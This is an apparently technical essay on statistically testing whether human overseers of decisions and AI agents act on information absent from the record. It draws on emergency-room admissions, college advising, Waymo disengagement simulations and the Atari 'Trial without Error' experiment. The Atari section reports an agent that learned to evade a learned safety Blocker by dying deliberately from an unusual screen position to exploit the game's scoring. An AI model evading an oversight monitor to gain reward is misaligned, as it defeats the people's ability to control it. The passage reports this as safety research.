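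Suppose there are 10 informative pairs and the physician was right in 9. Random swapping makes each pair right with probability one half, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns. One pattern has all ten pairs right and ten have nine right, so the probability of getting at least 9 right by chance is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. τ would be about 0.006 because it counts only about half of the ties. If she had been right in 7 pairs, the probability of doing at least as well by chance would be about 0.17.

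The same test can distinguish the two warehouse supervisors whose stops looked identical in the log. Suppose their buttons record a decision without halting the robot. The camera image never changes, so any two runs match. In 250 random pairs, the supervisor who hears forklifts would have about 20 informative pairs and be right in nearly all of them, while the one who presses at random would have about five and be right in half.

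### Why imperfect matches weaken the guarantee

If the hypothesis is true and the paired records are identical, the probability that τ is at most α is no more than α + 1/(K + 1). With K = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most 0.051. For imperfect matches, Alur and colleagues prove a weaker bound:

P(τ ≤ α) ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1).

The extra term arises because the test swaps the decisions in a pair with probability one half, when the correct probability may be different. Suppose physicians admit 80% of patients with one record and 70% of patients with a similar one. If they admit exactly one patient from such a pair, the probability that it is the first is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63. This differs from one half by 0.13, and ε is the largest such difference in any pair.

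With ten pairs and ε = 0.13, the extra term is about 0.75, which makes the guarantee almost useless. Even an ε of 0.01 adds 0.63 with 100 pairs. The bound describes the worst case, but false alarms also occur in practice. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three continuous features and an expert who had no private information. When they used all 250 possible pairs, the test gave a false positive for private information every time, because the expert was reacting to small differences between the paired records that also affected the outcome.

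Using only the closest pairs reduces this problem but makes real information harder to detect. In another simulation, the expert was right in 70% of pairs. The test detected this about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40.

More data allow closer matches, but the matches improve slowly when there are many features. With nine continuous features, doubling the number of pairs without weakening the bound would take roughly 512 times as many patients. Camera images have far more than nine dimensions, so two images will almost never match closely. A tester can instead match cases on an algorithm's prediction, but that only shows whether the human adds something to that algorithm.

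### Patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

The study used records of 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. X consisted of the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. These are blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient had heart failure, liver disease, black stools or a fainting episode. The score sorts the numerical readings into bands, so many patients have identical records. Scores run from 0 to 23, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

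Alur and colleagues recorded an adverse outcome if a patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one. The table compares the physicians with simple rules based on the score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome who are admitted, and specificity is the share of the others who are sent home.

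| Decision rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Using the score to decide admissions is arguably better than relying on physicians' judgment. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have avoided many unnecessary admissions while missing only slightly more of the patients who needed care. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to send home someone with a dangerous bleed than to admit someone unnecessarily.

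The physicians nevertheless did far better than chance at telling apart patients with the same record:

| Pairs | Pairs with different records | Informative pairs | Physicians right | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 0 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 0 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 265 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

In the row with 1,000 pairs, every match is exact, so ε is zero. The probability of being right by chance in at least 42 of 44 pairs is about one in 18 billion. The table lists this only as "below 0.001" because the researchers ran 1,000 repetitions. The physicians' decisions therefore contained information about the recorded outcome that no algorithm could have extracted from the nine inputs. The physicians may have asked, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous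 but do not count towards the score.

Some of this information may be in the hospital's records but not in X. For example, the physicians could see a patient's exact haemoglobin level, while X contained only a band. Alur and colleagues checked this by matching patients on the exact readings. Of the 1,000 closest pairs, 42 were informative, and the physicians were right in 36 of those. None of the pairs matched exactly, so the guarantee is only approximate, but the bands do not seem to explain the result.

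X also omits the hospital and the physician. If one hospital admits patients more readily and also receives sicker ones, pairs drawn from different hospitals will make the physicians appear to have extra information about their patients even if they have none. Matching patients within each hospital would rule this out.

A more difficult problem is that the recorded outcome depends partly on the decision. An admitted patient counts as having an adverse outcome if a specialist treats the bleeding, but a patient sent home counts only if she dies or returns to the same hospital system. Alur and colleagues argue that this bias is limited because specialists, not emergency physicians, decide on treatment and because the data include readmissions.

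To see how large the bias could be, suppose physicians choose at random between identical patients, specialists treat 40% of those admitted, and 3% of those sent home come back. The physicians would then appear to be right in about 21 of every 22 informative pairs, the same rate as 42 out of 44. But this assumes that more than nine in ten of the treated patients would have recovered without treatment or sought care elsewhere if sent home. The bias is therefore implausible as a full explanation, though a smaller one could have exaggerated the physicians' success.

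### How a poor predictor can hold private information

It may seem odd that someone who predicts worse than a simple score can know something the score does not. Alur and colleagues show how this can happen with an invented example, in which the outcome is a number:

Y = X + U + noise.

X varies evenly between −2 and 2, U varies evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. An algorithm that receives only X predicts Y = X. A human expert knows both X and U but uses them crudely, predicting

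sign(X) + sign(U) + noise,

where sign is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The second noise term, also with a variance of 1, stands for the expert's inconsistency.

The algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. The best possible rescaling of the expert's predictions only reduces her error to 1.92. Yet ExpertTest detected her private information in 94% of simulated datasets of 1,000 cases. When the researchers added U to the record, so that she no longer had private information, the test raised a false alarm only 3% of the time.

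Her predictions would also improve the algorithm's. Subtracting sign(X) from her prediction leaves sign(U) plus noise. Adding a quarter of that remainder to the algorithm's prediction reduces its error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

### Judges who do worse than a model of themselves

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied judges who decide whether defendants should await trial in jail or at liberty. In one analysis, a model trained to predict the judges' decisions from the case records did better than the judges themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that unrecorded influences, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly added noise.

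The selective labels problem arises here too, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly addressed this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release more people than others.

A model of a judge always gives the same answer for the same record, so it removes from the judge's decisions everything the record doesn't explain, including noise and any private information. If the model outperforms the judge, removing both did more good than harm. That is evidence of considerable noise, but it doesn't show that the judge had no useful private information.

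The best model of the invented expert's predictions, given X, is sign(X). Its mean squared error is 1.67, compared with 2.67 for the expert, even though she has private information that ExpertTest nearly always detects. Similarly, a robot that learns only the predictable part of a supervisor's behaviour could make fewer mistakes than the supervisor and still lack her information about the forklifts.

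### Correlating the residuals of two regressions

Economists developed a related test to find out whether people who buy more insurance know that they are riskier than their records suggest. The method that Chiappori and Salanié (2000) proposed in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* works roughly as follows for car insurance:

1. Use the insurer's records, x, to predict the probability p(x) that a driver buys comprehensive cover rather than the compulsory minimum.
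2. Use the same records to predict the probability q(x) that she files a claim for an accident that was her fault.
3. Let c be 1 if she bought comprehensive cover and r be 1 if she filed a claim, and otherwise 0. Calculate the residuals c − p(x) and r − q(x).
4. Test whether the two residuals are correlated.

For example, suppose a driver had a 37% chance of buying comprehensive cover and a 7% chance of filing a claim, and she did both. Her residuals are 0.63 and 0.93, and their product is 0.59. If cover and claims are unrelated once the records are known, these products average zero across drivers. This is the same calculation as for two overseers watching the same scene, except that the outcome replaces the second overseer's decision.

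The records must include everything the insurer uses to set its prices, because the theory concerns drivers who look identical to the insurer and can choose from the same contracts (Chiappori 1999, *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*). Leaving out the age of the car, for instance, could by itself create a correlation between cover and accidents, because owners of old cars rarely buy comprehensive cover and may also have a different accident rate.

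Chiappori and Salanié applied the test to French drivers who had held a licence for up to three years and found a correlation close to zero. In *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, Maliar and Salanié (2024) repeated the analysis with neural networks on 6,333 drivers who had been licensed for no more than a year. The networks predicted both cover and claims much better than the original regressions. When the researchers grouped drivers by the age of their cars, the average correlation was still within about 0.004 of zero.

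So the drivers' unexplained choices contained almost no information about their accidents. But in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues found a positive correlation in a French dataset. A correlation of zero can also result from two opposite effects cancelling out. Some drivers may buy more cover because they expect to crash, while others buy it because they are cautious, and the cautious ones probably crash less.

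A positive correlation would also be ambiguous. Risky drivers may choose more cover, but drivers with more cover may also take less care, and Chiappori notes that data from a single period can hardly distinguish these two explanations.

### Why no test works for all continuous data

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) raises a general objection to tests of this kind. It proves that if the recorded data are continuous, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every possible case of conditional independence cannot detect any form of dependence more than 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

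The reason is that a continuous measurement has unlimited decimal places, which could encode anything. Suppose a test correctly detects that a supervisor in one warehouse is reacting to forklifts that the robot's sensors miss, and that in another warehouse the twentieth decimal place of a sensor reading happens to encode her decision. The data from the two warehouses are almost identical, so the test will give nearly the same results in both. But in the second warehouse, the sensor reading completely determines the decision, so the decision adds no information once the reading is known. Conditional independence therefore holds there, and the test has raised a false alarm.

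Practical tests avoid the problem by ruling out such cases. The theorem does not apply if the record can take only a limited number of values, as with the banded readings in the bleeding study. This is also true of one of the original insurance tests, which sorted drivers into cells by several yes-or-no characteristics and tested for independence within each cell (Maliar and Salanié, 2022, *Testing for Asymmetric Information with Neural Networks*).

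For continuous records, Alur and colleagues assume that the probability of each decision changes smoothly with the record. This is reasonable for physicians, who are unlikely to treat two patients differently because of a tiny difference in haemoglobin. It is less safe for an overseer who follows a sharp rule, such as stopping a robot whenever it crosses a painted line.

Shah and Peters propose a test that instead assumes the two regressions are accurate enough. It multiplies the residuals for each case, as in the insurance example, and calculates

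T = √n × (average product) / (standard deviation of the products),

where n is the number of cases. If the decision and the outcome are conditionally independent, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For this to work, the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n. With 10,000 cases, it should be well below 0.0001. If both regressions are equally accurate, the predicted probabilities should therefore typically be off by much less than 10 percentage points.

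The tester needs none of these assumptions if she already knows the probability of each decision given the record, as she would if a computer randomised the stops. Otherwise, she has to justify them from what she knows about the overseer and the data.

### When the test finds nothing

The overseer may still have private information even if ExpertTest does not reject the hypothesis. The bleeding study would have missed the physicians' information at the 5% level if it had stopped at 100 pairs, where τ was 0.061. In simulations with 200 cases and 25 pairs, an expert had to be right in about 75% of pairs for the test to detect her expertise 80% of the time, while with 1,200 cases and 150 pairs, being right in 60% of pairs was enough.

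Informative pairs are even scarcer when interventions and accidents are rare. If each occurs at 1% of moments and they are unrelated, only about one random pair in 2,500 is informative, so even a very long log can provide little evidence.

The test also detects only decisions that are better than chance. A physician who systematically misread a useful clue might be right in only 1 of 10 informative pairs. Her decisions would be strongly related to the outcomes, but τ would be close to 1. Shah and Peters's test would detect this relationship because it is sensitive to correlation in either direction. Both tests could miss an overseer who reads a clue correctly in one kind of scene and backwards in another, because the two effects can cancel out.

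Finally, the result applies only to the outcome the tester chose. A physician may admit a frail patient because he lives alone and could fall at home. If falls don't count as adverse outcomes, her decision looks like noise, even though she had a good reason that wasn't in the record.

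## College advisers: when the intervention changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that a decision does not change the outcome, but overseers usually intervene to change it. In the warehouse, a stopped robot never collides. Stops and collisions are therefore related under both supervisors, even the one who stops the robot at random and knows nothing about forklifts.

Suppose a tester sorts 10,000 runs into random pairs and looks for the informative ones, which differ in both decision and outcome. In every such pair, the stopped robot is safe and the other one collides. The random supervisor would produce about 49 of these pairs and the one who hears forklifts about 6, because she lets far fewer collisions happen. A test for a relation in either direction would therefore give stronger evidence of expertise for the random supervisor, who has none.

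| Supervisor | Collision rate in stopped runs | Collision rate in unstopped runs | Collision rate in stopped runs if nobody had intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears forklifts | 0 | 0.007 | 0.417 |
| Stops at random | 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The supervisors differ in the last column. A forklift was coming in 900 of the 1,080 runs that the first supervisor stopped, and about 450 of those runs would have ended in a collision. The runs that the random supervisor stopped were no more dangerous than the ones he did not stop. But the column consists of the outcomes Y(0) that the stops prevented, so the log cannot contain it. A Tesla driver interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) described the same problem: "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

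### Advising at Georgia State University

*Discretion in the Loop*, by Schechtman and colleagues, applies an adapted version of ExpertTest to college advising. It uses data from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, which assigned 520 students entering in 2016 to an intensive advising programme and 517 to ordinary advising. The intensive programme included software that flagged students at risk. Five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with the intensive-programme students over four years. After each meeting, they recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they had made, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling.

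Students in the programme earned better grades and more credits, and more of them had graduated after six years. The trial therefore shows that the programme as a whole worked, but not which interventions helped, because the advisers chose who received each one.

The study's causal graph has the same arrows as the warehouse graph, including the arrow from I to Y that the original ExpertTest model lacks. X is the student's administrative record, U is what the adviser learns in conversation, and Y is a later outcome such as the term's grades.

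### Three criteria for an expertly targeted intervention

Let Y = 1 be a good outcome, and let U have two possible values. The notation do(I = 1) means that the intervention takes place whatever the adviser would have chosen. For a student with record x and context u, an intervention is expertly targeted if it meets three criteria:

1. **Effectiveness.** It improves the student's chances: P(Y = 1 | do(I = 1), x, u) > P(Y = 1 | do(I = 0), x, u).
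2. **Targeting.** The context makes the adviser more likely to intervene: P(I = 1 | do(U = u), x) > P(I = 1 | do(U = 1 − u), x).
3. **Heterogeneity.** The improvement is larger in context u than it would be in the other context.

The supervisor who hears forklifts meets all three criteria when she stops the robot because a forklift is coming. Her stop raises the chance of avoiding a collision from 0.5 to 1. She is far more likely to stop the robot when a forklift is coming, and stopping it when there is no forklift would improve its chances by only 0.001. The random supervisor's stops are just as effective when a forklift is coming, but they fail the second criterion because a forklift makes him no more likely to stop the robot.

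### Why the records cannot show expertise

Schechtman and colleagues prove that no analysis of X, I and Y alone can establish that all three criteria hold. They construct two worlds with identical records. In one version of this construction, 800 students all have the same administrative records.

In the first world, 400 students have a problem that only the adviser knows about. She intervenes with all of them, and all of them succeed. She also intervenes with 200 of the other 400, chosen at random, and 100 of those 200 succeed. Nobody succeeds without the intervention. The records therefore show 600 students who received the intervention, of whom 500 succeeded, and 200 who did not receive it and failed.

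In the second world, there is no hidden problem. The adviser picks 600 students at random, and the intervention works for a random five-sixths of them. So the records again show 500 successes among those 600 students and none among the other 200, even though this adviser did not target anyone.

An experiment could tell the two worlds apart. If a computer chose the 600 students at random, about 450 of them would succeed in the first world and 500 in the second. The adviser's choices therefore added about 50 successes in the first world and none in the second.

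The records can still provide partial evidence. If an intervention is expertly targeted, I and Y will be related once X is known, unless two effects cancel exactly. But such a relation shows only that the intervention changes some outcomes, that something outside the record influences the adviser, or both.

### Five kinds of intervention passed

The researchers tested for this relation by swapping interventions between students with similar records. Unlike the original test, theirs was two-sided, because advisers may concentrate on struggling students, and a helpful intervention can then be associated with worse outcomes.

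The researchers removed incomplete records, which left 424 students, and tested whether each kind of intervention was related to a grade point average (GPA) of at least 3.5 that term and to enrolment in the next term. Five kinds had a statistically significant relationship (p < 0.05).

| Intervention | Related outcome | Informative pairs | Pairs in the stated direction | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
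| Develop or review a degree plan | High GPA | 111 | 70 | 0.040 |
| Ask the student to make an appointment | Lower GPA | 121 | 76 | 0.040 |
| Correct the schedule | Lower GPA | 87 | 55 | just under 0.050 |
| Warn about degree progress | Lower GPA | 98 | 63 | just under 0.050 |
| Recommend a schedule | Enrolled next term | 32 | 24 | 0.040 |

These relations are much weaker than the one for emergency physicians, who were right in 42 of 44 informative pairs (95%). Here the share is 63% to 75%.

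The number of tests matters a lot for results this close to the threshold. Twenty interventions tested in two directions make 40 tests per outcome, so about two would pass at the 5% level even if there were no real relationships. The researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which roughly multiplies the smallest p-value by 40, the second smallest by 20, the third by 13.3 and so on.

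With 1,000 random repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which becomes 0.040 after correction. Schedule recommendations passed with exactly this value, but if one repetition had done as well as the real data, it would have been 0.080. Chance alone would produce at least 24 of 32 pairs in the right direction about 3.5 times in 1,000, so it was somewhat lucky that no repetition did. The researchers corrected the tests for grades and enrolment separately. Treating all 80 tests as one group would leave at most two of the five interventions below 0.05.

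The list also changes with the choice of data. One adviser kept poor records, and excluding that adviser's students raises the p-value for schedule recommendations to 0.16. Including students whose transfer status was unknown removes schedule corrections and progress warnings from the list and adds two other interventions. Degree planning passes only when the GPA threshold is 3.5. Asking the student to make an appointment is the only intervention that passes for grades in every version.

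The five kinds account for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions analysed, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three were plausibly targeted using information outside the record. This estimate includes every intervention of a kind that passed the test, although the test cannot show how many of them were targeted. The share falls to 48% without schedule recommendations, and to 12% if only requests to make an appointment are counted.

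A more basic problem is that X left out the grades students earned at university, because the test was not designed for data that change over time. X included only what the university knew at enrolment, such as high school grades and test scores, plus the current semester. An adviser who warns students who had poor grades last term could therefore seem to have private information, even though any early-warning system could use those grades too. As with the robot arms, X should include the history before anyone looks for hidden causes.

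The matching may also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Enrolment data never change, so the same two students can be paired semester after semester. If one is always disorganised and the other never is, the test counts largely the same comparison several times.

### What the advisers wrote

The advisers also left 1,888 written comments, which are better evidence of what they knew. Some mention details that an administrative record is unlikely to contain. One adviser helped a student who could not walk far choose classes in nearby buildings. Another advised a student to drop a maths course and take it in the summer, after the student said they felt uncomfortable with it and needed to give it special attention.

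The comments also suggest a simple explanation for the most robust result. Advisers gave a reason for asking a student to make an appointment in 157 comments, and in 109 of them the reason was low engagement, usually because the student had missed an appointment or hadn't scheduled one. This supports the explanation that these requests are associated with lower grades because advisers direct them at struggling students, rather than because the requests harm students. But a university could easily record missed appointments and give that data to the software.

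When advisers' comments gave a reason for recommending a schedule, it was always that the student had asked to discuss it. Students who ask about next term's courses probably already intend to come back, so the recommendations could be associated with enrolment even if advisers had no skill. Advisers tailored the schedule to the student in at least 81 cases, but the log records only that they recommended one. It omits how they tailored it, which is probably where their knowledge mattered most.

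Degree planning was the most common intervention, but only six comments gave a reason for it. The researchers also examined three interventions that had clearly failed the test. Two were made for mostly administrative reasons, such as unpaid bills, and the third for reasons much like those for schedule corrections and progress warnings. The comments therefore fit the test results fairly well, but they cannot show how the same students would have done without the advice.

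### Simulating the run without the intervention

For an agent, developers can sometimes estimate the missing outcome by simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the self-driving car company Waymo did this for test drives near Phoenix, where trained operators could take over at any time. After a disengagement, the company proceeded as follows:

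1. Start a simulated car with the real car's position and motion just before the operator took over.
2. Feed the recorded sensor data to the same version of the driving software and let it drive for a few seconds.
3. Check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else.
4. If so, replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and check again.

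Step 4 is necessary because other people respond to what the car does. For example, the software might slow the car for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the operator might take over to keep the car moving. The driver behind then has no reason to brake. If the simulation slowed the car but kept that driver's recorded movement, it would show a collision that probably would not have happened.

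Over 6.1 million miles, Schwall and colleagues counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, including two real collisions that would have been worse without the operator. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Most disengagements had nothing to do with safety, so this figure does not show that the operators resemble the random supervisor. The relevant comparison is between safety-related disengagements and similar moments when the operator did not take over.

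The result also depends on how the simulated people behave. Waymo's models gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary and may be distracted. In one case, Waymo assumed that the driver of a car coming the wrong way at night was too impaired or tired to react, and in the simulation the car hit the stationary Waymo vehicle at 29 mph. A driver who swerved might have avoided the collision.

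The replay uses the car's own sensor recordings, which is a more serious limitation for the question of hidden causes. If the sensors never detected an object, the simulated car can't hit it. Similarly, a replay of the warehouse robot's camera footage would lack the fact that the informed supervisor was reacting to. It would show the robot crossing a clear aisle safely every time, and all her stops would look unnecessary.

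Sometimes the hidden object appears later in the recording, and the simulator needs to use that part. This matters especially for driving world models, neural networks that generate video of what a car would see after a given action. Waymo (2026) describes using its world model to check whether a car that yielded could safely have driven on. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested two other models on 186 cases from a conventional simulator, which could produce the correct answer by rerunning the same scene with a different action.

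In some cases, a car emerged from a side street after the action changed. The models received only the new action and the video up to the change, and they tended to leave the car out. They scored 0.24 to 0.38 overall on a scale from 0 (event missing) to 1 (event reproduced). Adding evidence from the rest of the recording raised the scores to 0.64 to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues assumed that other road users would not react to the changed action, an assumption they consider reasonable for about a second.

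A longer simulation also has to account for learning. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) reran a simulated delivery task with the same random numbers but without one user's corrections. The other users then intervened in somewhat different places and for different reasons, and the differences were larger than new training seeds would explain. Removing one stop from a learning robot's history can therefore change which later stops happen.

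### Letting some errors proceed

The most direct way to observe Y(0) is to let the agent continue. When the possible harm is small, a system can record the overseer's objection without acting on it immediately. For instance, a shopping agent could put the wrong toothpaste in the basket, as long as the user can remove it before paying. The designers should decide in advance which actions qualify. If the overseer decides case by case, she will hold back only the interventions she considers unimportant, and her private information will again influence which outcomes the log contains.

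Alternatively, a computer can randomly withhold some interventions. Suppose it ignores one in ten stops in the warehouse. With the supervisor who hears forklifts, it would ignore stops in 108 runs, leading to about 45 collisions. With the random supervisor, there would be five or six. Even 20 withheld stops would produce about eight collisions with the first supervisor and one with the second.

This also corrects the estimate of risk, which was 0.0066 based on the original log. Each withheld stop stands for ten stops, so the 45 collisions count as 450. Adding the 59 collisions from the runs she left alone gives 509 in 10,000, so the true risk of never stopping the robot is 0.0509.

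This causes 45 collisions, so it is acceptable only if they do little damage, for example with a slow robot carrying empty boxes and a foam dummy in place of the forklift. People may behave differently in such a setting, and the results may not apply to real forklifts. The supervisor also shouldn't know which stops the computer will ignore, since she might press the button earlier or more often to compensate.

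Randomly delaying some stops is milder than withholding them. The computer could carry out some stops immediately and others after a few seconds, then compare how often the robot got into trouble during those seconds. This would suit robots that often free themselves when stuck. It measures the effect of stopping later rather than never, so it would miss any harm that takes longer than the delay to appear.

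Schechtman and colleagues suggest randomly assigning advisers to students. This would help separate the advisers' contribution from the software's, but it would not by itself show what would have happened to a particular student without a particular piece of advice.

### Outcomes that the intervention cannot change

If withholding interventions is too dangerous, a tester can instead look for a negative control outcome, which the hidden variable influences but the intervention does not. *Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (2025) gives an example from a study of COVID-19 antibodies, where the negative control outcome is respiratory symptoms from other causes. The antibodies should not prevent those symptoms, so any remaining relation between antibodies and symptoms would suggest a hidden cause, such as how many people someone meets.

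In the warehouse, a sensor on a gate beyond the aisle could record whether a forklift passes through shortly after each decision. A forklift would pass after 83% of the informed supervisor's stops and 1.1% of the runs she left alone. For the random supervisor, both figures would be 10%. Stopping the robot prevents the collision but not the forklift's arrival, so this test would distinguish the two supervisors without allowing extra collisions.

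The outcome must be sensitive to the hidden variable and insensitive to the intervention. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) sets out these two requirements for experiments on people simulated by language models. The gate fails the first requirement if forklifts usually turn off before reaching it, and the second if a stopped robot blocks their way. A relation with the gate sensor also doesn't show that forklifts cause collisions, so the tester has to know that from elsewhere.

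Autumn grades in the advising data could also serve as a negative control, because an adviser's warning the following spring cannot change them. If students who receive warnings had lower autumn grades than others with the same enrolment data, the enrolment data leave out something related to the advisers' decisions. The researchers could add autumn grades to X, match the students again, and see whether the warnings are still related to spring grades.

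## Atari games: a learned overseer that worked at first and failed later

A learned intervention model can stop working even when the overseer has no private information. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari games and block its worst moves, then replaced the person with a classifier trained on those decisions. The experiment is a useful control case because everything that prompted the overseers to step in was visible on a screen.

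### Training a replacement for the overseer

The researchers defined one catastrophe for each of three games. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly happens when the Coyote touches the bird. An overseer can prevent all of these at the last moment, so she needs no skill at the game.

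The experiment had three phases:

1. For about four and a half hours, Saunders or Sastry watched a new agent play at reduced speed. When it proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained a convolutional network, the Blocker, to predict from the screen image and the proposed action whether the overseer would block it.
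3. The Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed, with nobody watching.

In this scheme, the human overseer stays until the Blocker performs well on held-out data. Accuracy would be a poor measure because catastrophes are rare. In Pong, the overseer labelled 120 catastrophic actions, about one in every 166 observations. Recall is more relevant but hard to measure with so few examples. If a fifth of the 120 were held out, a classifier that missed 12% of catastrophes would still catch all 24 held-out catastrophes about one time in 20.

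The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Saunders and Sastry's team wanted it to miss no dangerous actions, so they accepted false alarms. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. A threshold of 0.05, for example, would block an action scored at 0.1, which a threshold of 0.5 would allow. But even a threshold of 0.05 would miss a dangerous action in an unfamiliar scene if the network scored it at 0.001.

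### Results in the three games

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The researchers also tried the Pong Blocker on agents with other designs, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it stopped every attempt to enter. This is a harder test than a held-out sample because such agents may reach situations that the original agent rarely reached.

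In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker kept the death rate very low at first, but after 16 million frames the rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. Agents in this game tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent found another by moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. That position looks different from the usual ones, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger.

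The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, or from 20 deaths per 10,000 frames to one. Without oversight it was 50. (The short version that Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) published under the same title covers only Pong and Space Invaders, so it omits the failure.)

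### Label errors and thin coverage

Correcting the labels did not change the kind of input the Blocker received, so it would not have helped if the overseers had been reacting to something missing from the image. The twentyfold drop is therefore good evidence that most of the failure did not come from a hidden variable. It is not conclusive, because the agent in the new run may not have found the same trick. The remaining deaths are also unexplained. They may reflect missing history, since the Blocker received one image at a time and could not tell which way the Coyote was moving, whereas the overseer could.

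The correction also added no frames, so it does not show how much thin coverage contributed. Coverage was clearly a problem in Space Invaders, where the overseer's own interventions made it worse. After she blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. Although the intervention was correct and its cause was visible on the screen, the agent had learned to avoid far more of the screen than necessary.

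Thin coverage matters more when the agent is still learning, because the agent can learn to reach the positions the Blocker misses. Suppose a Blocker fails to recognise only one in 1,000 dangerous positions. If the agent enters dangerous positions at random, the Blocker will miss 0.1% of them. But if dying in that one position raises the score, the agent will eventually go there in every game. The Blocker will then miss nearly every death, so its recall will collapse even though neither the Blocker nor the overseer's rule has changed.

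Hidden confounding can look much the same. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that an unobserved confounder would also appear as a shift between the training data and later situations, but would hurt performance even with unlimited data. One way to tell the two apart is therefore to collect correctly labelled examples from the new situation and retrain the model on the same inputs. If the problem was coverage, the errors should mostly disappear. In the warehouse company's second building, a supervisor's labels would teach the robot to ignore the lamp, a spurious feature, but the robot still couldn't predict when she would stop it for a forklift.

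Forgetting is another possible reason for late failures. The researchers also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophes but free to cause them, and these agents never completely stopped. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the agent always chose its top-rated action, it attempted no catastrophes with learning switched off, but 0.079 per episode with learning on. An agent that returns to a dangerous action late in training may therefore have forgotten the penalty rather than misinterpreted it.

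### What the Blocker and the agents received

The Blocker and the agents it supervised did not receive the same images.

| | Image | Colour | Earlier frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Game screen at reduced speed | Yes | Yes |
| Blocker | 105 × 80 pixels | Yes | No |
| Pong and Road Runner agents | 42 × 42 pixels | No | Through a memory network |
| Space Invaders agent | 84 × 84 pixels | No | Last four frames |

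The Blocker's success shows that the interventions were predictable from its own input, but not that they were predictable from the agent's. The Pong and Road Runner agents received grey images made by averaging the red, green and blue values, so pure red and pure blue of equal strength became the same grey. If an overseer blocked a move whenever a light on the screen was red and allowed it whenever the light was blue, the Blocker could predict every decision, but the light's colour would be a hidden variable for the agent. The agent can also have information that the Blocker lacks, since it may be able to infer from memory how the Coyote is moving.

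Saunders and colleagues did not test whether the interventions were predictable from the agent's inputs. To do so, they could have trained a second classifier on the agent's images and history, with the same labels, and compared its log loss with the Blocker's on held-out games.

Pong offers some indirect evidence. Once trained, the agent proposed a catastrophic action only about once in 100,000 frames, so its small grey images contained enough information for it to avoid the forbidden zone. But an agent can avoid the zone by staying well clear of it, which doesn't require predicting exactly which moves the overseer would block.

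In this scheme, the Blocker stays active for as long as the agent runs, so it can prevent accidents even if the agent has learned the wrong thing from its penalties. The mismatch would matter much more if developers removed the Blocker and relied on what the agent had learned.

### Robots that learn when to step in

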